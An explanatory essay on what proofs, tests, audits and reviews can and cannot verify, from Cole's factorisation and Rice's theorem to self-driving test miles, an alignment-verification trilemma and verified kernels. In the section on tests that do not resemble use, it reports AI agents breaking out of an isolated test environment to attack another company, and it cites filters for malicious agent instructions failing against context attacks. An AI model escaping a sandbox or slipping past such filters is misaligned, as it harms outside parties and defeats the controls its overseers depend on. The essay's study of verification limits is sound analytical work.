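# What tests, audits and proofs cannot check, in institutions and in AI

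## What a check consists of

To verify a piece of work is to show, by a procedure that other people can repeat, that it meets a stated standard. Mathematicians verify a proof by going through it line by line, engineers test a bridge by loading it before it opens, and accountants check a company's books against its bank's records. Such checks matter because almost everyone relies on work they could not have done themselves. Some claims, such as that a ministry is well run or that a strategy is sound, have no agreed procedure for checking them, so institutions rely on inspectors, referees and hearings instead.

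AI systems have made the subject more pressing, because they now produce work faster than people can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts written by AI, and about 42% of the main results came with a version a computer could check. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, report these figures and expect software to do most of the checking at that scale. They also propose a simple way of dividing a check into parts, which works just as well for checks that don't involve a computer.

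### The parts of a check

A claim is a statement, in ordinary words, that someone wants others to rely on. Eigner and colleagues tried their scheme on several claims, including one that the largest value of the function *x*e<sup>−*x*</sup> for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The largest value, reached at *x* = 1, is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so whether the claim is true depends on what its author meant by "0.37".

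A specification is a precise statement of what the work must satisfy. Here it could be that the maximum equals exactly 37/100, or that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375, the range that rounds to 0.37. The artefact is what the check runs on, in this case a pair of formal theorems written in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). The evidence is what the checker examines to reach a result, here a proof that the function never exceeds 1/e and a precise bound on e. The verdict is the checker's result about the artefact. Lean confirmed a disproof of the exact reading and a proof of the rounded one. Only the person who wrote "0.37" can decide which of the two settles the original claim.

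A statistical analysis has the same parts under other names. The artefact is a script that someone runs on a data file, and the verdict may be "p < 0.05". That verdict applies to the data and model the script uses, but does not establish that the published paper describes the same data and model.

### Two places where a check can fail

Errors in the checking process can make the verdict wrong. A testing program may have a bug, a technician may misread an instrument, or an auditor may add up a column wrongly. A check's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its verdict to be reliable but that the check itself does not examine. For a Lean proof, this includes the core program that checks the steps and the computer it runs on.

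The trusted base of a mature proof assistant is probably not a major worry. Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that a false result would get through only if the faulty proof happened to exploit an unknown error in the prover. He thinks it much more likely that the user has set out to prove the wrong thing. This is a practitioner's judgement, supported by an example rather than a count of cases. While working for Amazon's drone programme, he looked at collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed that two objects were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft do not do and which would make the software unnecessary.

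That proof was correct, but it assumed simpler conditions than those in which the drones had to fly. The fidelity gap is the difference between what is claimed and what the checked artefact states, and checking the artefact more carefully does not narrow it.

A formal proof can differ from the original argument even when the theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked for the argument in Lean. The chatbot found the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who took that result as a check on the original argument would have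 wrongly believed that the argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues report mismatches of the same general kind in OpenAI's formal version of its Navier–Stokes proof.

Someone who asks for a check should know whether they want to check only that a result is true or also that their own reasoning holds. A check of the result needs an artefact that states the same result, with the same conditions and quantities, which Eigner and colleagues call statement fidelity. A check of the reasoning needs an artefact that also follows that reasoning, which they call argument fidelity. They also warn, in a point that applies well beyond mathematics, that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other, so agreement between checkers is no evidence that either checked the right thing.

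### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking is useful largely because it can take much less work than doing. The factorisation of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 in 1903 shows how large the difference can be. The French friar Marin Mersenne had listed this 21-digit number as prime in 1644. By the end of the nineteenth century, the mathematician Édouard Lucas had calculations indicating that it was not. His method could show that a number had factors without finding them, so a reader who doubted him had little choice but to repeat the calculation.

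Frank Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, went after the factors themselves and presented them to the American Mathematical Society on 31 October 1903. The printed paper, Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), records how he got there. Any factor of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608, and with this and similar restrictions he sifted the first sixteen million numbers. He found nothing. (The smaller factor turned out to be about twelve times larger than that.) He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, since *a*² − *b*² always splits into (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*). A series of remainder conditions cut the possible values of *a* down to a sequence with steps of more than 1.3 billion, and further sifting left one candidate, *a* = 381,015,982,504. It gave

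2<sup>67</sup> − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

A reader can check this without any theory of remainders. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit products and some addition, which a careful person can do with a pencil in minutes. How long the search took is less certain. The historian Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces the famous answer, "three years of Sundays", to a single source, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, whose stories historians tend to distrust. Corry also describes a 1997 factorisation that shows the same contrast between searching and checking. A team at Purdue University spent about 100,000 computer hours splitting a 167-digit number into two factors, which a computer can multiply back together in well under a second.

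Cole's factors are an example of a certificate, extra evidence that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that programs for complex tasks should always supply one. Suppose a program must decide whether a host can seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If the program outputs only "yes" or "no", the host has to take the answer on trust. But it can also supply a seating plan with a "yes", or, with a "no", a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The host can follow this argument without knowing how the program found the ring, or why one always exists when the seating fails. The host therefore has good reason to trust this particular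 answer even if the program is long and full of bugs.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred algorithms of this sort, and of many problems for which nobody had yet found a suitable certificate. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes partly by whether such certificates exist. But outside computing, there is often no equivalent of Cole's two factors.

Suppose a ministry recommends sanctions on a neighbouring state and claims that they will bring it to negotiate within two years without raising the risk of war. An official checking the recommendation can easily confirm that the memo's trade figures and its account of the treaties are accurate. But to judge the central claim, she has to work out what the neighbour's leaders want, what else they could do, how allies will respond and which alternatives the ministry passed over. The ministry was supposed to have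 done this analysis for her, and although the memo may guide her through it, she still has to do it herself. Waiting two years wouldn't fully settle whether the sanctions worked either, since the neighbour might have negotiated anyway.

Rejecting such a proposal can still take little work. If the whole plan depends on closing a port that the neighbour stopped using last year, that fact alone is enough to reject it. Approving the proposal takes as much work as producing it did, which is perhaps why reviewers of plans and strategies are much better at finding faults than at certifying that there are none.

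### Sound checks and complete checks

A check is sound if it never passes a bad case and complete if it never rejects a good one. Neither property is enough on its own, because a check that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete.

McConnell and colleagues trace partial checks on multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The best known, casting out nines, shows that a check can be complete without being sound. It reduces each number to a single digit by adding up its digits, repeating the process on the result until one digit remains. For Cole's two factors this gives 1 and 1, whose product is 1. For 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 written out, it also gives 1, so the factorisation passes. Every correct multiplication passes, so the check is complete. It is not sound, because swapping the last two digits of the long number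 gives a wrong product with the same digit sum, which also passes. If errors fell at random, about one wrong answer in nine would pass.

Certificates tend to err in the opposite direction, by causing users to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. If a program gives the right answer with a damaged certificate, the user rejects both. Something similar happened when Eigner and colleagues used MATLAB, a package for mathematical computing, to check the claim about 0.37. MATLAB found the peak and its exact height but could not prove that no other value was higher, so the result was "inconclusive", although Lean had proved the statement. A user who treats "inconclusive" as a failure will reject some true results. That policy is usually right for a drone but may not be for a cancer screening programme.

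Soundness and completeness are relative to a specification. A sound and complete check against the wrong specification does not narrow the fidelity gap.

### Five kinds of check

The word "check" covers procedures that examine quite different things.

| Kind of check | What it examines | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every case that a precise statement covers | A mathematician who reads the steps, or a proof assistant |
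| Test | How the work behaves on chosen cases whose right answer the tester already knows | The maker, the buyer or a laboratory |
| Audit | Records, usually a sample of them, against written rules and outside evidence | An outside examiner with access to the records |
| Expert review | The work itself, against the standards of a field | People who do similar work |
| Adversarial hearing | The evidence and arguments of two opposed parties | A judge or jury who gathered none of the evidence |

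Of the five, only a proof covers cases that nobody has examined. A test can miss bugs in any case the tester did not try, and McConnell and colleagues cite the flaw in Intel's Pentium processor as an example. They also note that a proof about an algorithm on paper does not guarantee that a program written from it is correct, which is another instance of the fidelity gap.

The five also differ in how much of the specification is written down. For a proof, all of it is. An auditor works from published rules but has to interpret them, and an expert reviewer carries much of the standard in her head. This affects how much it matters who does the checking. Anyone can repeat Cole's multiplication, so it doesn't matter who did it first or who paid them. Two reviewers of the same manuscript may reasonably disagree, so the reader has to consider their competence and independence, meaning freedom from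 pressure by the party whose work they judge.

### Established, observed, proved to others

"You can't verify that" may express any of three complaints, and they call for different remedies.

Saying that something cannot be checked may mean that nobody can establish the fact at all. Whether a treaty prevented a war, for example, depends on what would have happened without it. No archive records that, so more access and more inspectors would not help.

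A fact may be uncheckable because someone knows it but an outsider cannot observe it. A seller knows the lowest price she would have accepted, but the buyer does not. A factory manager knows whether the night shift skips the safety procedure. An inspector with a key to the factory would solve the second problem, but not the first.

Saying that a fact cannot be checked may also mean that an outsider can see it but cannot prove it to a third party. A professor who works beside a research assistant every day can tell that the assistant has stopped trying, and the assistant may know it too. But if the dispute reached a court, the professor would have little evidence beyond her own word. Economists call this kind of quality observable but unverifiable, using "verifiable" in the narrow sense of provable in court. The lack of proof limits what people can usefully write into a contract.

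These can't be neatly ranked. A court can compel a bank to produce records that a company's customers will never see, so a fact may be provable to a judge but hidden from the people it affects.

### Three claims put through the scheme

A program sorts a list of numbers if no number in the output is larger than the one after it and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to forget. The University of Washington lecture slides *Another classic mis-specification* show a program that meets the first requirement by overwriting the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Case Study*, a tutorial for F*, a programming language built for proofs, starts with a deliberately weak specification that lets the program discard repeated numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 may come out as 1, 3. In both cases, a proof assistant could correctly confirm that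 the program meets its specification. Once the specification includes both requirements in full, a proof can show that the program sorts every possible list.

Suppose a company states that it held €4 million in cash on 31 December. The specification is the accounting rules that define cash and fix the date, and the artefact is the entry in the accounts. An outsider lacks evidence that does not come from the company. A bank statement from the finance director's files could be forged, and a reader of the accounts could not tell. An auditor gets independent evidence by writing to the bank directly. Some fidelity gap remains even then. Investors may read the figure as a sign that the company can pay its bills, but a company that borrowed the money on 30 December and repaid it on 2 January would report the same balance.

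The claim that a school is good fails at an earlier step, because there is no agreed specification of a good school. Parents, employers and pupils want different things from a school, and some of those things become visible only decades later. There are plenty of artefacts to check, such as exam results, attendance figures, inspection reports and parent surveys, and a check on any of these can be sound. An inspector can confirm, for example, that 80% of pupils passed mathematics. If everyone agreed on a narrow definition, such as how much the school adds to what its pupils learn, the evidence would still be hard to get, because it would have to include what the same children would have learned elsewhere.

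## Limits set by computation and by sampling

Some claims, such as the claim that a school is good, are hard to check because people don't agree on what they mean, but others are hard to check even when everyone agrees on their exact meaning. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can answer certain precise questions about every computer program. Some failures, including some that could cause a plane crash, are so rare that no feasible amount of testing would reveal them.

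### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It can be hard to know whether a program will finish or run forever. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop if it finds one. Nobody has found such a number since Christian Goldbach raised the question in 1742, but a long unsuccessful search does not show that the program would never stop.

The halting problem is to write a program that, given the text of any program and an input for it, always correctly replies "finishes" or "runs for ever". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists, though *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that his own version concerned the equivalent problem of whether a machine would ever print a given symbol. The proof supposes that a program H solves the halting problem, and uses H to build a program that H gets wrong.

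1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
3. If H replies "finishes", D goes into an endless loop. If H replies "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text. If H replies that D finishes, D loops for ever. If H replies that D runs for ever, D stops.

H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

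Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's outputs for given inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

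The proof uses a reduction, which turns one question into another. Suppose a bank has a perfect checker for whether a program can ever print the master password. For any program M, we can write a wrapper that runs M with its output switched off and prints the password once M finishes. Since the wrapper prints the password if and only if M finishes, the checker could determine whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve, so the bank cannot have such a checker. The same method works for other properties if the wrapper ends with a suitable different action.

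Running a program on an input that causes a leak shows that it leaks, but no single run can show that it never leaks, because that claim covers every input and every moment. Kang and Kim prove that no AI model, however good, can get round this by proposing attacks to try one by one. Whatever rule the model uses for giving up, it will give up on infinitely many programs that do have a flaw, because a series of failed attacks looks the same whether no attack exists or the search has not reached it yet.

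### What the theorems allow

Turing and Rice proved that no single procedure can always finish and always be right about every program. Programmers can still check a great deal if they give up at least one of these requirements.

People can prove things about a particular program. If a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, it will never reach 7, because it starts even and adding 2 keeps it even. This short argument covers infinitely many steps. Kang and Kim describe the general method, which is to find a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves and that rules out the failure. No one is guaranteed to find such a property, even for a safe program.

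Language designers can also restrict what programmers write. If a language requires the number of repetitions of each loop to be set before the loop begins, every program finishes. Some questions about outputs are still undecidable, so designers who want more certainty allow only a small, fixed number of states, which a checker can list in full. These restrictions prevent programmers from writing some useful programs in the language.

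A checker may also return "unknown". Many compilers reject a program unless they can establish that it never confuses a number with text. They reject some harmless programs, which the programmer then rewrites until they pass. Alternatively, with proof-carrying code, the programmer does the hard part of finding a proof and sends it with the program. The receiving computer only has to check the proof, which is mechanical.

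Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting theorem does not apply to them. A checker could in principle list every state the machine can reach. But a memory of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) nevertheless propose restricting advanced AI to finite designs that always halt, because each one could then be checked. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking finite systems one at a time does not provide a general method for checking all of them, and that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out such a method. This objection applies to an AI that keeps rewriting itself, since its developers would want a guarantee for versions that do not exist yet, but not to an AI that is checked once and then left unchanged.

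### Certificates, NP and interactive proofs

A question can have a definite answer but take too much computation to settle. The host who had to keep quarrelling guests apart at two tables could always get a short proof of whether it was possible, either a seating plan or a ring of an odd number of guests, each quarrelling with the next. With three tables, a seating plan still proves a "yes", but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short for a "no". Trying every arrangement is impractical, because 100 guests can sit at three tables in about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> ways.

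NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The three-table problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP.

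A verifier who can ask questions can check more claims than one who only reads a certificate. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty right answers are therefore strong evidence that the colours differ, although the man still cannot see the difference.

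Around 1990 computer scientists found that interactive proofs, which work on this principle, can establish a "no" in the three-table problem. The seating rules are turned into a formula that equals 1 for an allowed seating and 0 for any other, so the prover must show that the formula adds up to 0 over all seatings. The verifier takes the guests one at a time. For the first guest, the prover supplies a short formula for how the total depends on that guest's table number, and the verifier checks that its values for the three tables add up to the claimed total. The verifier then replaces the table number with a large random number, which matches no table but still works in the formula, and asks the prover to justify the value there. A prover who lied about the total must have sent a wrong formula to pass that check. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so the prover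 almost certainly now has another false statement to defend. After the last guest, the verifier calculates the original formula once, using the random numbers, and checks that the result matches the prover's last claimed value.

The prover may need enormous computing power, but the verifier does only about a hundred small checks and one calculation. Proposals to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge draw on this result, but the result depends on turning the whole claim into a formula.

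### What a run of passed tests shows

People usually run tests when nobody has a proof. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none. Testing can still support the weaker claim that failures are rare, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers try it on *n* cases drawn at random from those uses. It passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

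(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were any higher than 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*n*, and call this the rule of three. (It does not mean that the program has a 95% chance of being that reliable, which would also depend on how reliable such programs usually are.)

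To support a claim that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. For many programs, they could run these overnight. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at the same time would still take 340 years.

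In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid such long test times. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Faster testing helps if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a month and testers can run ten a second, the test takes about 16 days. But flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, and at that testing rate the same test takes over a million years. Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed did not help much either. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

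Engineers also hoped to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a vote among their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out rarer shared failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably miss it.

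Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Society could use such systems with limited confidence in their safety, do without them, or openly accept a weaker requirement. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still thought the argument held. Cheap computers had made very large simulated tests possible, but doubts remained about the testing software and its method for identifying correct outputs. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on how much failure-free testing is practical for the system in question, and they denied having fixed it at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

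### Test miles for self-driving cars

American drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

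Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so they presumably passed 275 million in July. This distance does not meet the RAND condition, because the condition allows no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to the local news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the figure for human drivers also counts deaths regardless of fault. By the same arithmetic, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and further deaths would raise it more.

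Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, though the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

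Kalra and Paddock seem to have been right that driverless cars would be in public use before there was enough data to judge their safety. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and gathered most of this evidence afterwards, so passengers and other road users bore the risk in the meantime.

### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their cases at random from the situations the system will meet, and that the system stays the same. If the tests omit a situation that makes up 1% of real use, the system could pass a million tests and still fail every time that situation arises. The rule would then put the failure rate at no more than three in a million, when the real rate could be 1%.

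Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers selected cities with practically no snow and leaves out freeways, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out. Driving more miles in those conditions would not establish a limit on how often the cars would crash in a blizzard. In May 2026, according to *Data*, Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Software updates cause a related problem, because miles driven on the old software are evidence about the new software only to the extent that it behaves the same way.

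Random tests give even less protection against an attacker, who picks the inputs. An attacker who knows about a flaw can trigger it at the first attempt, even if ordinary users would meet it only once in a billion uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which filters meant to catch malicious instructions to AI agents did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context.

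### The alignment-verification trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines the limits on computation and on sampling into one claim about AI. It defines an AI system as aligned if the system scores above a set threshold on a stated objective, taking every possible input into account. It claims that no check for alignment in this sense can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though any two are possible. A check is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

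| What the check gives up | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers for small networks | A correct verdict, sometimes after an impractically long wait |
| Completeness | Programs that calculate safe bounds on outputs | A valid certificate for some inputs and "inconclusive" for the rest |
| Soundness | Benchmark scores and trial attacks | A quick verdict that may pass a bad system |

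Agarwal first argues that a sound and complete check cannot be tractable. For systems able to run any program, this follows from Rice's theorem. Language models in use have fixed limits on text length and numerical precision, so Agarwal accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to them. For these models, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and on the unproved but widely held belief that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

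Agarwal then argues that a sound and tractable check cannot be complete. A fast checker can try only finitely many inputs, and for any such set, some bad system gives the same outputs as a good one on those inputs. A sound checker has to reject the bad system, so it also rejects the good one.

Agarwal acknowledges that these ingredients are well established and claims credit for combining them, but the combination is not entirely new. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) had already included both a computational and a statistical barrier among its "five pillars of impossibility". Gumbau Mezquita also uses results from logic to derive a trilemma with the same three properties.

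The argument about finite inputs has a more serious problem, because it assumes that the checker sees only outputs. In Agarwal's example, a system has a single setting, θ, and outputs 1 for every input above θ. It is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests can distinguish a setting of 0.04 from one of 0.06 only if an input falls between them. But a checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, and that check is sound, complete and fast. Developers can read every number inside their own networks, so this barrier applies mainly to outsiders who can only send questions. It still isn't easy to work out a large network's behaviour from its numbers, but that difficulty is the computational barrier again, so the two barriers are less independent than Agarwal claims.

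Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 across a square of inputs. The checker tracked the range of values each unit could take and combined the worst cases. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square and returned "inconclusive" for those covering 64% or more. This mostly shows that the checker was crude, though Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the trilemma. The 32 units divide the square along at most 32 straight lines into at most 529 pieces. The output changes linearly within each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner. A computer could check every corner almost instantly and get an exact answer for the whole square.

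Worst-case results often mean less in practice than they seem to, since the cases people care about may not be the worst ones. Agarwal reports that exact solvers are practical for moderately sized components such as embedded controllers, though they do not scale to large systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reasonably argues that the hardness results count against a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use, but do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

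Engineers can often choose a restricted system. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to recommend doses for a drug pump. It may be impossible to prove much about the network, but a few lines of ordinary code between it and the pump can refuse any dose above a fixed maximum, and a proof about those lines holds whatever the network recommends. The proof does not establish that a dose below the maximum is right for the patient. To prove that, someone would first have to define the right dose in enough detail for a computer to check.

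## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves unproved

One careful person can verify by hand a few lines of code that cap the dose from a drug pump. For longer programs and harder theorems, people use proof assistants such as Lean. Computer scientists spent decades arguing over whether a machine-checked proof is a good reason to trust a program. AI systems now write these proofs in bulk, and mathematicians have begun a similar argument about theorems.

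### The social-process argument

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued from three premises that program verification was bound to fail.

1. A written proof does not by itself make mathematicians confident that a theorem is true.
2. They gain confidence when other mathematicians read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work.
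3. Nobody will do any of this with a proof that a program is correct, because such proofs are long, dull and specific to one program.
4. So a proof that a program is correct cannot give people much confidence in the program.

De Millo and colleagues had plenty of examples for the first premise. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had recently proved results that contradicted each other. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the Americans. For the second premise, De Millo and colleagues pointed out that mathematicians had found more than fifty proofs of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, and that each new one made the result more believable.

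The third premise rests on the size of working software and how often it changes. The French national railways' payroll program, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Such specifications fill volumes and may change daily, and a one-line change can ruin a program. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof about one version would hold for the next.

They also imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". He still would not know what the program does outside its specified limits, and he might remove safeguards because he thought it could not fail. They added that the verifier would never actually return "VERIFIED", since any program of a useful size has faults.

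### Lamport's and Fetzer's replies

Communications of the ACM printed a large batch of letters about the paper. In one, published in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport accepted that mathematicians publish false theorems but denied that "a general election" decides whether a theorem is correct. He compared programmers who only run tests to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. He wanted the journal to require an argument for the correctness of each program it published. The argument would have to meet the standard mathematicians expect of one another, but it would not have to be a formal proof.

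Another correspondent disputed the step from the third premise to the conclusion. He wrote that programmers trust a compiler although nobody reads the machine code it produces, and that they could trust a verifier in the same way. He also thought that proofs would survive most changes, because an unaltered subroutine keeps its proof. But he conceded that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that there is "no way of proving what users want".

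The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof starts from axioms about how a machine behaves, so it can establish only what an abstract machine that obeys those axioms will do. Only observation can show whether a physical computer obeys them. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory even if every step of the proof is correct. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what happens when a program runs. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn it for publishing the paper.

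Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but it applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, which engineers still find worth doing. His argument is more useful as a prediction that the faults remaining in verified software will be where the axioms wrongly describe the software's surroundings.

### Where verified software has failed

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the computer. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that the kernel seL4 meets its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took around 20 person-years, 11 on the kernel itself and the rest on tools and methods. Ordinary use had revealed 16 faults in the C code before the main proof work began, and that work revealed another 144.

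The team stated that their proof assumes the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all work correctly. In 2013 researchers removed the assumption about the compiler, for one type of processor, by checking the compiled code directly against the C code. The proof does not cover timing, so one program may still learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

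De Millo and colleagues were wrong that a useful program could never be verified, but partly right about how much work changes would take. One new feature affected less than 5% of the seL4 code, but repairing the proof took about another person-year. Most of the old proof still held, however, which De Millo and colleagues had seen no reason to expect.

Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. They used a tool they had written to generate random C programs, which helped them find more than 325 bugs in various compilers. In CompCert, they found some errors in the part that reads the source code, which had no proof at the time, and a description of one processor that omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers. After about six years of computing time, they had found no case where the proved part produced wrong code, although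 they had found such errors in the corresponding parts of every other compiler they tried.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers that exchange messages. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. One system assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do.

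These results are strong evidence against the social-process argument as a claim about confidence. Hardly anyone has read the 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, yet proofs of this kind have removed nearly all the errors from the code they cover. Most of the remaining faults were where Fetzer's argument would lead us to expect them. However, experts chose all of these systems for their fairly compact and stable specifications, so the results are little evidence of how well proof would work for a railway payroll system.

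### The trusted base and the price of a proof

One of the 1979 letters asked who would verify the verifier. Designers of proof assistants answer by keeping the part that must be trusted small. In Lean, complicated programs may search for a proof, but a much smaller core program rechecks every step, so a bug in the search can waste time without getting a false theorem accepted. Other people can write their own versions of the core. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture about which formulas are hard to calculate. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independently written checkers accepted it. Their agreement makes a bug in one checker much less of a worry, but it doesn't reduce the worry about a mistake in the formal statement, because all three used the same one.

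Until recently, machine-checked proof took too much work for most people to use. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann calculated that seL4 had needed 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for each line of code, and he predicted that AI would make verification common. A 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues gives his prediction some support. They gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean. The tasks were short, and the models did not have to work out what the specification should be.

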